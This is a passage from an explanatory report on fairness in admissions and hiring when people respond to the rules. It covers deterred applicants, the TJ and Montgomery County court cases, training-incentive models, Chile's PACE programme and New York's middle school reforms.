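| Admission rate among applicants | 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Admission rate among eligible people | 30% | 15% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

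Comparing only applicants shows equal admission rates both times, which suggests that nothing has changed. Comparing all eligible people shows that a 15-percentage-point gap has disappeared. Comparing each group with its own past shows that A has lost a quarter of its seats, even though the school treats applicants from A and B identically.

Admission rates among applicants can even make a rule seem to favour the group it deters. Suppose another school admits every strong applicant and nobody else. Groups A and B each have 1,000 eligible people, including 300 strong ones. In A, all the strong people and 300 others apply, so the school admits 50 percent of A's applicants. People in B expect bias, so only 200 strong people and 50 others apply, and the school admits 80 percent of them. B has the higher admission rate, even though 100 of its strong members did not apply.

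### When a group stops applying

Low success rates can discourage future applicants, because people who see few others like them get in may lower their estimate of q. If the organisation then adapts its rule to those who still apply, it may serve the missing group even worse.

Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, model this feedback between a firm and its users. The share of each group that participates depends on how well the firm serves that group. In their illustration, the benefits b<sub>A</sub> and b<sub>B</sub> that a typical participant from each group receives must satisfy b<sub>A</sub>² + b<sub>B</sub>² ≤ 1, so beyond a certain point the firm can serve one group better only by serving the other worse. A group's participation rate is

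1 / (1 + e<sup>−20(b − 0.62)</sup>),

which rises steeply when b is around 0.62.

Suppose a training agency faces these conditions, with 100 people in each group. It starts with a course that suits group A slightly better, then repeatedly redesigns it to suit the people attending.

| | Benefit per participant, A and B | Participation, A and B | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting course | 0.75 and 0.66 | 93% and 70% | 116 |
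| First redesign | 0.80 and 0.60 | 97% and 40% | 102 |
| Second redesign | 0.93 and 0.38 | 100% and 1% | 93 |
| Third redesign | 1.00 and 0.01 | 100% and 0% | 100 |
| Equal benefits | 0.71 and 0.71 | 85% and 85% | 120 |

If nobody reacted, the first redesign would raise the total benefit from 115.9 to 116.2. But many people in group B leave, so the total falls to 102. The agency then has even less reason to design the course for B. Equal benefits would have kept most of both groups and produced the highest total.

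Ordinary fairness constraints may not prevent this. If an agency wants similar participation rates but assumes that participation won't respond to its decisions, no possible redesign will appear to affect the gap. Raab and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes the response into account:

1. Make small random changes to the policy and measure how participation and total benefit respond.
2. If the gap in participation is above a chosen limit, change the policy in a direction that narrows it.
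3. Once the gap is within the limit, change the policy to increase the total benefit without exceeding the limit.

They prove that, with small enough steps and under certain assumptions, this process approaches a policy that keeps the gap within the limit and that no small permitted change could improve. A very different policy might still be better, and the gap may exceed the limit along the way.

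Raab and colleagues review other solutions from earlier research. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues limited the harm to whichever group the system served worst. Raab and colleagues think this may be hard to justify to stakeholders because it changes the firm's objective without stating a fairness target. Xueru Zhang and colleagues worked out in advance which policies would be acceptable, but this requires knowing exactly how people will respond.

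The guarantee from Raab and colleagues is harder to apply to schools. It assumes that the benefits a firm can offer don't depend on how many people participate, but with 450 seats, 300 extra applicants reduced everyone's chance of admission from 50 to 37.5 percent. A school also selects students only once a year, and parents might well object to small random changes in its admission rule.

### Deterred applicants in employment law

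US courts have long recognised that a discriminatory rule can harm people who never apply. *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned a trucking company that kept Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its better driving jobs. The Supreme Court reasoned that if an employer put a "Whites Only" sign on the hiring-office door, its victims would include people who saw the sign and left. But people who hadn't applied had to prove they were qualified and would have applied if the company had not discriminated.

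In *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, decided the same year, the Court considered Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. National figures showed that these limits excluded about 41 percent of women and fewer than 1 percent of men. Alabama argued that the comparison should have used actual applicants. The Court disagreed, because people who knew they were too short or too light might not have applied.

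Both cases involved Title VII, a federal employment law under which a rule can be illegal because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Recent lawsuits over selective schools rely instead on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If a policy doesn't mention race and officials apply it evenly, challengers must generally prove both a discriminatory purpose and an unequal effect. Courts disagree about how to measure that effect.

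### Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax

Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology, known as TJ, is a highly selective public school in Virginia. Until 2020, applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.0 and an algebra course. They paid $100 and took three standardised tests. Those who did well enough wrote further essays and submitted teacher recommendations.

The Fairfax County School Board then abolished the fee and the tests. It gave each public middle school in the area places for 1.5 percent of its eighth graders and left about 100 places open to all remaining applicants. Evaluators now consider grades, two written exercises, and "experience factors" such as low family income or attendance at a middle school that has sent few students to TJ. They don't see applicants' names or race.

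A parents' group called the Coalition for TJ sued, arguing that the board had designed the policy to reduce the number of Asian American students. A federal district court agreed in 2022, but the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the decision by two votes to one in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023). The table combines figures from that opinion with applicant numbers from Fairfax County Public Schools' *TJHSST Offers Admission to 486 Students*.

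| | Share of applicants, 2020 and 2021 | Share of offers, 2020 and 2021 | Success rate, 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 56% and 49% | 73% and 54% | 24.9% and 17.7% |
| Black | 6% and 10% | 2% or less and 7% | 5.0% and 11.2% |
| Hispanic | 8% and 11% | 3% and 11% | 7.7% and 16.3% |
| White | 23% and 24% | 18% and 22% | 14.5% and 14.9% |

The majority compared groups under the new policy. Asian American students made up a larger share of offers than of applications and had the highest success rate of any group, so the majority found no unequal effect. It rejected a comparison with earlier years because that would turn the old results into a permanent quota. It also found no evidence that the board had set out to reduce the number of Asian American students. Offers to low-income Asian American students rose from 1 to 51 under the new policy.

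Judge Allison Rushing dissented, pointing out that the success rate of Asian American students had fallen while those of Black, Hispanic and white students had risen. Under the majority's test, she argued, a government could openly try to harm a group and cut its success rate from 90 to 30 percent, as long as no other group had a higher rate. Justia Verdict's *Fourth Circuit High School Case from Virginia Offers Controversial and Seemingly Dubious* (2023) also criticises the majority for giving little explanation of why it excluded earlier results.

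More competition explains only part of the fall for Asian American students. In the figures the court used, the success rate for all applicants fell by about a sixth, from 19 to 16 percent, while the rate for Asian American applicants fell by more than a quarter. So the changes to the selection process probably mattered too.

It is less clear how much the new policy increased applications. The court reported nearly 1,000 more than the year before, while Fairfax County Public Schools counted 3,034, an increase of about 500. By the district's count, applications from Black students rose from 160 to 272. But the district had also expanded its outreach, according to WTOP's *In aim to boost diversity, Thomas Jefferson High offers 550 spots* (2021). Applications also varied before the reform. Fairfax Connection's *Admissions to TJ Continue to Exclude Poor and Black Students* reports 3,160 applicants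 in 2018, 220 of them Black. Two years after the reform's first admissions round, the total had fallen to 2,548, according to Fairfax County Public Schools' *Class of 2027 Continues to Reflect Expanded Access*.

The Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* in 2024. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, writing that the appeals court had in effect permitted intentional discrimination as long as it was not too severe.

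### Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County

The Supreme Court has since agreed to consider the applicant comparison in a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The district once relied on parents to put their children forward. In 2017 it began reviewing every fifth grader's records and inviting promising students to take part. It also began comparing students' test scores with those of students at schools with similar poverty levels.

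A parents' group sued in 2020, arguing that these changes were designed to reduce the number of Asian American students, who were concentrated at low-poverty schools. During the pandemic, the district replaced its selection process with a lottery for students who scored well compared with others at similar schools, and later decided to keep it. The parents then challenged the lottery instead. In its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the Association for Education Fairness says that students at the lowest-poverty schools had to reach the district's 93rd percentile in maths to enter the lottery for the science programmes, compared with the 60th for those at the highest-poverty schools.

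The choice of comparison affected the district court's rulings. In 2021 the court let the challenge to the earlier process continue, partly because the acceptance rate for Asian American students had fallen. In 2022 it dismissed the challenge to the lottery, partly because Asian American students made up a larger share of admitted students than of applicants. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2026, following its decision in the TJ case.

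The parents make three main arguments against the applicant comparison:

- It protects racial balancing. A district could choose a target for each group, use a measure such as school poverty to reach it, and then cite the balanced result as a defence.
- Equal protection is an individual right. A student who suffers discrimination shouldn't have to show that enough other members of the same group did badly too.
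- It can prevent judges from considering evidence of intent. If the group's overall results are good enough, the case ends before a court examines why officials changed the policy.

The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) replies that an unequal effect means a policy is harder on one group than another, so courts have to compare groups. It also argues that the TJ decision didn't make the applicant comparison the only acceptable evidence. At all four schools, Asian American students' share of admissions was higher than their share of applicants. Their share of admissions fell from the year before at two schools and rose at the other two. The board adds that it adopted the lottery because of the pandemic, and that the parents identified no discriminatory statement by the officials responsible.

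Other appeals courts have taken different approaches. The Second Circuit allowed a challenge to an admissions policy at New York City's specialised high schools to continue, even though the number of Asian American students admitted had risen in some years. The policy made some Asian American students ineligible for a fifth of the seats. In a Philadelphia case, the Third Circuit held that a group's overall results are only one way to prove an unequal effect. In Boston, a district judge ruled in March 2026 that the right comparison was with the city's school-age population, and an appeal is pending.

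The Supreme Court agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). It will decide whether people challenging a neutral admissions policy must show that the targeted group did badly overall compared with its share of the applicant pool. Even if the parents challenging the lottery win there, they would still have to show that officials intended to discriminate, which the district court found implausible on the facts alleged.

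### Which population should count?

Neither side in the Montgomery County case proposes comparing admissions with the eligible population. Yet the two employment decisions that the Fourth Circuit cited to support its applicant comparison in the TJ case, *Wards Cove* and *Hazelwood*, compared an employer's workforce with the qualified people in the labour market. Those decisions better support a comparison with everyone eligible, whether or not they apply.

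The choice makes a large difference at TJ. The student figures below cover only Fairfax County in 2019, although the school also admits students from nearby districts.

| | Share of county students | Share of TJ applicants, 2021 | Share of TJ offers, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 19.5% | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| Hispanic | 26.8% | 11.0% | 11.3% |

Hispanic students' share of offers was about equal to their share of applicants, but less than half their share of all students in the county.

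Comparing applicants makes sense if the complaint is about how selectors treat them. The records already exist, and applicants have shown they want a place. A school also isn't responsible for every reason someone might prefer to go elsewhere. But the comparison is a poor way to judge a fee, a difficult application form or a reputation for bias, because these can affect who applies.

A district can also change whether a group receives its share of seats by changing who counts as an applicant. Suppose group A makes up 40 percent of the children whose parents apply but 20 percent of all fifth graders, and receives 30 percent of the seats. If only the children whose parents apply count, A receives less than its share. If the district screens every fifth grader and counts them all as applicants, A receives more than its share, even if the same children get in.

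Using eligible people avoids this problem and can show that a rule may be deterring a group. Public school districts often have the necessary data. Before the TJ reform, Fairfax staff looked at eighth graders taking geometry, an advanced course at that age. Most of the Asian American students in the course applied to TJ, while most of the Black, Hispanic and white students did not. Students with similar preparation in maths therefore applied at different rates.

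The fee, low expectations or a preference for another school could each explain that finding. To separate these causes, researchers need to see how applications respond to changes in the cost or the chance of success, as in the school reforms and hiring experiments discussed later. Without such evidence, a gap in applications among eligible people is a reason to investigate a rule but not proof that it is unfair.

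Defining who is eligible can be just as difficult. TJ's old rules required a grade average of 3.0. Fairfax County Public Schools' *Freshman Application Information for Freshman Class of 2030* lists a minimum average of 3.5 and honours courses as requirements. A student with a 3.2 average could have been eligible before but no longer is. If a court looked only at students who met the new conditions, it would miss anyone those conditions unfairly excluded.

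Choosing which geographic area to use for comparison causes similar problems. In *Hazelwood* (1977), 3.7 percent of the teachers recently hired by a suburban school district near St. Louis were Black. Black teachers made up 15.4 percent of teachers in the area with the city of St. Louis included, but 5.7 percent without it. The district argued for leaving the city out because the city's schools were trying to maintain a half-Black teaching staff, which might have drawn away teachers who would otherwise have worked in the suburbs. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide which area to use.

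A sensible approach is to use the population as it was before the challenged part of the rule could exclude or deter anyone. If the complaint is about how evaluators mark essays, the comparison should cover applicants. If it is about a fee, the comparison should include everyone eligible to apply, and if it is about a grade requirement, it should also include students below that requirement. This is consistent with *Dothard*, where comparing only actual applicants could have hidden the effect of the height and weight limits.

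Comparing results before and after a reform is useful for finding out who gained and who lost. The parents in the school cases are right that a sharp fall in one group's success can be evidence of what officials intended. But the old results are a poor standard of fairness if the old rule deterred people from applying. In the example with 450 seats, group A lost 75 seats only because more people from group B applied.

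## Can people's responses reconcile conflicting fairness criteria?

The conflict between group fairness criteria described earlier arises when groups have different base rates (shares of applicants who are qualified). But people become qualified partly by studying and training, and the allocation rule affects how much reason they have to do so. A rule that led the same share of each group to become qualified would remove the conflict.

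### When preparing is worth the cost

The economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published an influential model of this problem in 1993. Somerstep and colleagues describe a version in which an employer can't observe skill directly and relies on an imperfect assessment, such as an interview.

1. The employer sets a minimum score.
2. Each worker knows what training would cost them and decides whether to train.
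3. Everyone takes the assessment. Trained workers tend to score higher, but some of them fail and some untrained workers pass.
4. The employer hires everyone who passes and pays them the same wage.

If the wage is w, and a worker's chance of getting the job is t with training and f without it, the worker trains when

w × (t − f) > cost of training.

Suppose the wage is worth 10, and a worker's chance of meeting the employer's standard is 80 percent with training and 30 percent without. Training then raises the worker's expected wage by 5. If workers' training costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10, half of them train. If the employer lowers the standard so that the chances become 95 and 85 percent, training raises the expected wage by only 1, and 10 percent train. The table also includes a strict standard that few people can meet even with training.

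| Standard | Chance of a job, trained and untrained | Value of training | Share who train | Share who get a job | Share of those hired who are trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 25% and 5% | 2 | 20% | 9% | 56% |
| Moderate | 80% and 30% | 5 | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| Lenient | 95% and 85% | 1 | 10% | 86% | 11% |

Lowering the standard for a disadvantaged group can therefore raise or lower the group's skills. Moving from a strict to a moderate standard makes a job attainable and raises the share who train from 20 to 50 percent. If the standard is then made lenient, a job becomes likely even without training, so most people stop training. An employer who expected half the workers to keep training would predict that 53 percent of those hired under the lenient standard would be trained, but only 11 percent would be.

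In the model, two groups with identical costs can also end up with different skills. Suppose an employer doubts group B's abilities and applies the strict standard to B and the moderate one to A. Only 20 percent of B will train, compared with 50 percent of A, and the employer's records will seem to confirm the original doubts.

### Improving and gaming

In this model, training makes people better at the job. People can also raise their scores without improving, for example by learning tricks for a particular test. Computer scientists call the study of this behavior strategic classification. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* points out that in most of these models, people change what the rule measures but not whether they are qualified, so the base rates and the conflict between fairness criteria stay the same.

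Gaming can create new unfairness when it costs one group less than another. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 applicants for a course. In each group, 40 people are qualified, of whom 20 would score 75 on the entrance test and 20 would score 65. Of the 60 unqualified people, 20 would score 55 and the rest would score 40. A coaching class adds 10 points but teaches nothing useful. It costs $200 for people in A and $600 for people in B, who live further away and would lose wages. Everyone values a place at $500.

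| | Passes in group A | Passes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 60, no coaching | 40 qualified | 40 qualified |
| Cutoff of 60, coaching available | 40 qualified, 20 unqualified | 40 qualified |
| Cutoff of 70, coaching available | 40 qualified | 20 qualified |

Raising the cutoff to 70 keeps out the unqualified people who paid for coaching. But qualified people who would score 65 without coaching now need it too, and only those in A find it worth the money. As a result, the school admits twice as many people from A, even though the two groups are equally qualified and face the same rule. Smitha Milli and colleagues found in 2019 that, more generally, making a rule harder to game can impose unequal burdens.

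Publishing exactly what a test rewards is less risky if the easiest way to score well is to learn the subject. But even when people do improve, if training is harder or more expensive for one group, the same reward will lead fewer of its members to train, and the groups' base rates will differ.

### What equal base rates change

In the earlier school test example, 60 of 100 applicants in A and 30 of 100 in B were qualified, and the test passed 80 percent of qualified people and 20 percent of unqualified people in both groups. The training model can produce the same figures. If a place is worth 10, becoming qualified is worth 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 6, so people qualify when it costs them less than 6. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in A and from 0 to 20 in B, 60 percent of A and 30 percent of B will qualify. Now suppose something raises the qualified share of B to 60 percent.

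| | Group A | Group B at first | Group B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Qualified applicants who pass | 48 | 24 | 48 |
| Unqualified applicants who pass | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| All who pass | 56 | 38 | 56 |
| Share of those passing who are qualified | 86% | 63% | 86% |

The test hasn't changed, but it now satisfies equalised odds, predictive parity and demographic parity.

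Equalised odds alone does not bring this about. Patty and Penn (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* that equal error rates make a person's incentives independent of their group, as long as members of both groups value the result equally. In the example, becoming qualified is worth 6 to everyone, but B's costs are higher, so fewer of its members respond to the same incentive.

### Changing what the employer rewards

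Somerstep and colleagues propose that employers use their hiring policy to steer the population towards equal qualification rates across groups, and that the policy also satisfy all three group criteria once people have reacted to it. Both goals are met if, after that reaction, the groups have equal shares of people who are qualified, people the employer selects, and people who are both. In the last table, these shares are 60, 56 and 48 percent.

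An employer who can adjust only a hiring threshold can't equalise error rates and also close the gap between groups. Somerstep and colleagues prove this for a labour market in which the assessment works equally well for both groups, and one group has either lower starting skills or higher training costs, but not both. Equal error rates require the same threshold for everyone, which gives everyone the same chance of a reward for training, and that isn't enough to close the gap. A separate threshold for the disadvantaged group could strengthen its incentive to train, but the error rates would then differ.

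The result changes if the job uses many skills, only some of which people can improve. The employer gives each skill a weight in the hiring decision, and the weights can differ by group. Suppose people can learn programming but can't change their reaction speed. Giving programming more weight for the disadvantaged group increases its members' reward for learning to program. Changing the weight on reaction speed affects who gets hired without affecting how much anyone trains. With enough skills of both kinds, an employer can use the weights on improvable skills to equalise qualification rates and the weights on fixed skills to equalise errors.

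To find suitable weights, the employer would:

1. predict how each worker in a sample would train in response to a proposed policy
2. estimate the three shares for each group after that training
3. add a penalty to the employer's objective for any gap between groups, and find the best policy
4. increase the penalties where gaps remain, and repeat.

In simulations where one group had lower starting skills and higher training costs, this method almost eliminated the gaps for the workers used to choose the policy. Some gaps remained when Somerstep and colleagues tested the policy on other workers.

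The feasibility proof assumes that skills follow a bell curve, that the cost of improving rises with the square of the effort, and that the groups differ in only one way. The employer must also know how people will respond, which Somerstep and colleagues acknowledge is a serious limitation. The method measures fairness only after the workforce has adjusted, so people who apply before then may face unequal error rates.

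Somerstep and colleagues argue that this approach can repair past inequality while treating both groups fairly. Their claim holds for the three group criteria, but not necessarily for individuals. Because the weights can differ by group, two people from different groups with identical interview results may have different chances of getting the job.

### Changing the size of the reward

In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, the political scientists Elizabeth Maggie Penn and John Patty use a two-stage method that instead changes the stakes, meaning how much better off a person is with a favourable decision than without one.

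The first equalises error rates by adding randomness to the decisions. Suppose the school's test passes 90 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones in group A, but 80 and 20 percent in group B. The school could give A the same rates as B by accepting 87.5 percent of the people in A who pass and 12.5 percent of those who fail. This makes decisions about A less accurate than they could be.

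The second stage sets the stakes so that the same share of each group qualifies. For group g, that share is

H<sub>g</sub>(r<sub>g</sub> × (t − f)),

where r<sub>g</sub> is the stakes and H<sub>g</sub>(c) is the share of the group whose cost of qualifying is no more than c. In the running example, stakes of 10 lead 60 percent of A to qualify. To reach 60 percent in B, the school must persuade people with costs of up to 12, so the stakes must be 20. A scholarship worth 10 for successful applicants from B would be enough.

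The same decision would be worth twice as much to someone in B. Penn and Patty compare this with means-tested benefits and fines that depend on income. The larger reward seems reasonable if it offsets an extra cost, but the school would pay it according to group, not individual circumstances. At a cost of 8, someone in B would prepare and someone in A would not. The scholarship would also go to people in B who could have qualified at little cost.

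Unequal stakes are not always necessary. Penn and Patty give three examples in which some people have negative costs, meaning they would choose to qualify even without a reward.

| Group Y's costs compared with group X's | Share who qualify without a reward, X and Y | Share who qualify under the policy, X and Y | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher throughout | 50% and 16% | 50% and 50% | Reward Y only |
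| Higher on average, but less spread out | 50% and 16% | 84% and 84% | Same reward for both |
| Lower on average and less spread out | 50% and 84% | 16% and 16% | Same penalty for both |

In the second example, many people in Y have moderately high costs but few have very high ones, so a large enough reward brings Y level with X. The third policy makes the groups equal by discouraging people from qualifying, which is a bad result. Penn and Patty rule it out by separately requiring that no policy leave fewer people qualified than there would be without it.

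The two proposals make different assumptions about disadvantage. In Somerstep and colleagues' approach, the groups change until their qualifications no longer differ. Penn and Patty treat differences in costs and in the accuracy of the test as permanent, so the unequal stakes may have to be permanent too. They also assume that the decision-maker knows the spread of costs in each group and that everyone wants the favourable decision, whether or not it is accurate. They present their method as a proof of what is possible, not a recommendation.

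Neither model limits the number of places, so both are harder to apply to schools. If 60 percent of each group qualified in the running example, 112 people would pass the test and compete for 60 seats. A lottery would give each of them a 54 percent chance of a seat. At the original stakes of 10, becoming qualified would be worth about 3.2 instead of 6, so fewer people would prepare.

### Why equal groups may drift apart

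Even if a policy made two groups equally qualified, they might not stay that way. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model a college that admits the strongest candidates in each generation. Attending college makes someone more likely to be a strong candidate in the next round, after the population reproduces itself. Nobody in the model chooses how much to prepare, so any differences come from chance and the effect of college.

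The college fills every seat, takes strong candidates first, and admits them at the same rate from each group. Suppose groups A and B have 100 people each and the college has 50 seats. If A has 60 strong candidates by chance and B has 40, the college admits 30 people from A and 20 from B. Now suppose that people who attend have a 90 percent chance of being strong in the next generation, compared with 30 percent for those who don't. On average, A will then have 48 strong candidates and B will have 42, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 6. If those who don't attend have a 10 percent chance instead, the gap shrinks to 8, so differences between the groups last longer when attending college has a larger effect on people's chances of being strong.

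Pokharel and colleagues prove that these gaps disappear on average over the long run, but chance keeps creating new ones, especially in small populations. A slight advantage for the leading group can make a gap permanent. Suppose that people in A who miss out on college have a 35 percent chance of being strong instead of 30 percent, because they know more successful people who can help them. The groups then settle at about 50 strong candidates in A and 44 in B, even though the college treats equally strong candidates equally in every generation.

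### Texas and Chile

Evidence from Texas suggests that a preference can lead people to prepare more. Akhtari and colleagues found that racial gaps narrowed there after race-conscious admissions returned. They also used national data on the SAT, a university entrance exam, to estimate the effects on white and minority students separately. Both effects were positive, which suggests that the gaps did not narrow because white students did worse. Minority students improved most where the policy had most increased the reward for extra work, as the training model predicts. However, the Supreme Court ruling that brought the policy back was not an experiment, so other changes in the affected states could have contributed.

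In an experiment in Chile, students prepared less when they were offered preferential college admission. The country's PACE programme guarantees admission to a selective college to students at disadvantaged schools who finish in the top 15 percent of their class. They must sit the national entrance exam, but their score doesn't affect the guarantee. In 2016 the government expanded PACE to 64 schools chosen at random from 221 that were eligible. *Beliefs and the Incentive Effects of Preferential College Admissions* (Tincani, Kosse and Miglino, 2026) compares these schools with 64 of the others, following 9,006 students for five years after high school.

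The design makes it easier to isolate the effect on preparation. Schools announced the programme after the enrolment deadline, so students couldn't switch schools to benefit from it. PACE also added places to the regular ones, so it didn't make ordinary admission harder.

| | Schools without PACE | Effect of PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to a selective college | 11.4% | +4.1 points |
| Enrolled in the first year | 8.5% | +3.0 points |
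| Still enrolled, or graduated, in the fifth year | 5.0% | +1.5 points |
| Maths test in the last year of school | – | −0.10σ |
| Study effort, from a survey | – | −0.09 standard deviations |

The enrolment gains went to students who were already near the top of their class, while effort fell among a much wider group. Before the programme began, students at these schools had scored 1.4σ below regular college entrants. A further fall of 0.1σ is small by comparison, but it widens that gap.

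If students had judged their chances correctly, those near the 15 percent cutoff should have worked harder, and the fall in effort should have come mainly from students well above the cutoff who would have struggled to get in through the exam. Tincani and colleagues found neither pattern and concluded that students were responding to mistaken beliefs. In the schools without PACE, 43 percent of students believed they were in the top 15 percent of their class. Those who took the entrance exam had expected, on average, to score about 0.6 standard deviations higher than they did. Many students at PACE schools probably thought their place was safe.

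Effort did fall most among students who believed they were far from the cutoff, particularly those who thought they were above it. The survey took place after PACE started, so the programme could have influenced these beliefs, although further checks suggest this doesn't explain the result. Tincani and colleagues found no evidence that changes in teaching or school support were responsible.

Lower effort may also have made students less likely to stay in college. Among students who had been in the top 15 percent before the programme began, 61.4 percent of college entrants from PACE schools were still enrolled or had graduated in the fifth year, compared with 65.4 percent from the other schools. PACE may also have drawn in students who would have found college harder anyway. Tincani and colleagues use a model of students' choices to estimate that 77 percent of the link between effort at school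 and staying in college is causal.

They then used the model to simulate other policies. If all students had held accurate beliefs about their chances, PACE would not have reduced effort, but it would have raised enrolment by less. A planner who assumed that students knew their chances would have failed to predict the fall in effort. This is a problem for any attempt to equalise groups by steering their preparation, because the planner needs to know what people believe about a rule as well as what the rule does.

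In the simulations, correcting those beliefs by telling students at PACE schools their true chances of admission and of finishing college made them study even less. Telling them only that effort at school helps people succeed in college reduced the fall in effort and preserved the enrolment gains. But the government would then be knowingly leaving students with false hopes, which is hard to defend if many later drop out. Extending the guarantee beyond the top 15 percent would add more dropouts than students on track to graduate.

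Despite the fall in effort, PACE seems to have helped the students it targeted. In *How Far Can Inclusion Go?*, Carlana, Miglino and Tincani (2024) used the same random expansion and the admission cutoff, and found that PACE improved labour-market outcomes after college for the average targeted student, especially women.

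## What happened when schools and universities changed their admission rules?

Enrolment after a reform reflects both the new rule and people's responses to it. To separate the two, researchers can work out who would have received which place under the new rule if everyone had applied as before, then compare that with the actual outcome. This requires applications from before and after the change, which New York's school system has shared with researchers.

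### Two reforms in New York

In 2019, two of New York City's local school districts made their middle schools less selective. Angrist and Idoux report in *Selective Admissions and School Segregation* (2021) that before the change, 80 percent of middle schools in District 15 (north-west Brooklyn) and 57 percent in District 3 (Manhattan's Upper West Side) selected students by grades and behaviour, compared with 33 percent across the city. District 15 ended this screening and reserved 52 percent of each school's seats for students who were low-income, learning English or homeless. District 3 kept the screening but reserved a quarter of seats for low-income students with poor school results.

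Angrist and Idoux measured segregation with an isolation index, the average share of a student's schoolmates who belong to the same group. In 2018, 22 percent of the city's middle school students were Black, but the average Black student attended a school that was 48 percent Black. They rescaled the index so that 0 means every school has the same mix as its district and 1 means that the groups never share a school. If I is the isolation index and s is the group's share of the district, the usual formula is

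(I − s) / (1 − s).

Suppose half of a district's students have low incomes, and the average low-income student attends a school where 70 percent of students do. The rescaled index is then 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Cutting the index by 24 percent, the estimated effect in District 15, would lower that average from 70 percent to about 65 percent.

Angrist and Idoux estimated the reforms' effects by comparing the change in each reformed district with the change in districts that kept their rules. The William T. Grant Foundation's *Reducing Segregation in New York City* gives later estimates from the same research project.

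| Change in segregation | Economic, 2021 estimate | Economic, later estimate | Racial, 2021 estimate | Racial, later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 15 | −24% | −30% | −16% | −13% |
| District 3 | −9% | −8% | No effect | No effect |

The reforms had a larger effect because families changed where they applied. Students in both districts applied to more schools, and low-income students with below-average test scores listed more competitive ones, where they now had a better chance of admission. When Angrist and Idoux simulated the new rules with no change in families' behaviour, the effect on the mix of students offered places at each school was a third as large.

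Some families then turned down their offers and left the public school system, which halved the reforms' effect. In District 15, these figures imply that economic segregation would have fallen by roughly 16 percent if nobody had reacted. The new applications alone would have made the fall 48 percent, but departures reduced it to 24 percent. By Angrist and Idoux's own estimates, the reforms therefore reduced segregation about one and a half times as much as they would have without any response, although they say that the two responses essentially cancelled out.

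Ignoring students who leave can make a reform look much more successful. Margolis, Dench and Hashim (2023) estimated that economic segregation in District 15's sixth grade fell by 55 percent, a larger drop than Angrist and Idoux found. Angrist and Idoux reported a similar gap between their estimate and the one in an earlier version of that study, and they attribute it to their measure accounting for students who left.

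The departures were concentrated among white and high-income students.

| Share enrolling outside the public system | District 3 before | Change in points | District 15 before | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | +6 | 18% | +8 |
| High-income | 11% | +7 | 17% | +8 |
| Asian | 12% | +9 | 7% | 0 |
| Hispanic | 7% | +4 | 9% | +1 |
| Black | 13% | −1 | 18% | −7 |
| Low-income | 9% | 0 | 9% | −1 |

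Black students in District 15 became less likely to leave, so not every change in enrolment worked against the reform. The estimates for smaller groups are less reliable. The Foundation's later account reports no increase in departures among Asian students, although the 2021 estimate for District 3 was an increase of 9 points, with a standard error of 5.

Angrist and Idoux link the departures to a change in potential classmates. After the reforms, white students received offers from schools where the others offered places had lower earlier maths scores, by 0.23σ in District 3 and 0.25σ in District 15. This explanation is plausible, but the same families also faced less predictable admissions, and the comparison can't fully separate the two possible causes. WXY's *D15 Diversity Plan Evaluation* describes the reverse pattern in the 2000s, when District 15's schools adopted screening and some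 began to attract more high-income students.

The departure figures cover students who turned down a public school place, so they would leave out families that moved away or chose a private school before applying. The reforms took place in two unusually diverse districts with heavy screening, so the effects might differ elsewhere. Long-term comparisons are difficult because the city soon changed the rules again. According to West Side Rag (2020), the city stopped District 3's schools from using academic results to decide who qualified for the reserved seats.

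### Extending the reforms across the city

Idoux then used a model of families' choices to predict the effects of city-wide reforms. In the model, a family may leave a school it likes off its list because its child is unlikely to get in. The model predicts that removing academic screening everywhere would reduce segregation only modestly, much less than removing priorities based on where students live.

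Idoux estimates that admission criteria account for about half of the segregation in New York's middle schools, and that families' preferences and where they live account for the rest. The Foundation concludes that admission reforms alone are unlikely to cut segregation by more than half.

The model predicts changes in applications and enrolment but not house moves. This omission matters most for the reform with the largest predicted effect. In Park and Hahm's simulation of a lottery, moving house cancelled about half of the lottery's effect.

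Preferences can also change after a reform. Idoux and Corradini (2024), in *Overcoming Racial Gaps in School Preferences*, found that New York students with more diverse middle school classmates later applied to more diverse high schools. Black and Hispanic students benefited most, because they also enrolled in high schools that did more to raise achievement. A survey of parents suggested that applications changed because students became more interested in diverse schools and their families knew about more of the options. A middle school reform could therefore reduce high school segregation a few years later, an effect that a model with fixed preferences would not predict.

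Departures may be a smaller problem elsewhere. Rothstein, Umosen and Walters (2026), in *School Choice and Segregation*, studied kindergarten applicants in Oakland, California. Children who received an offer from their first-choice school were more likely to stay in the district, so a rule that gave fewer families their first choice could lead more of them to leave. But in a simulation that gave low-income students priority at schools in high-income areas, segregation fell substantially and few additional students left.

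According to a summary of the study by the California Policy Lab, the overall share of students with offers from preferred schools did not fall. This probably helps explain why so few left, since the new priorities changed which families were disappointed but not how many. The result still comes from a simulation of how families respond to offers, whereas families in New York faced a real change in their schools. Some of the New York families who left may have objected to the new mix of students, even at a school they had listed.

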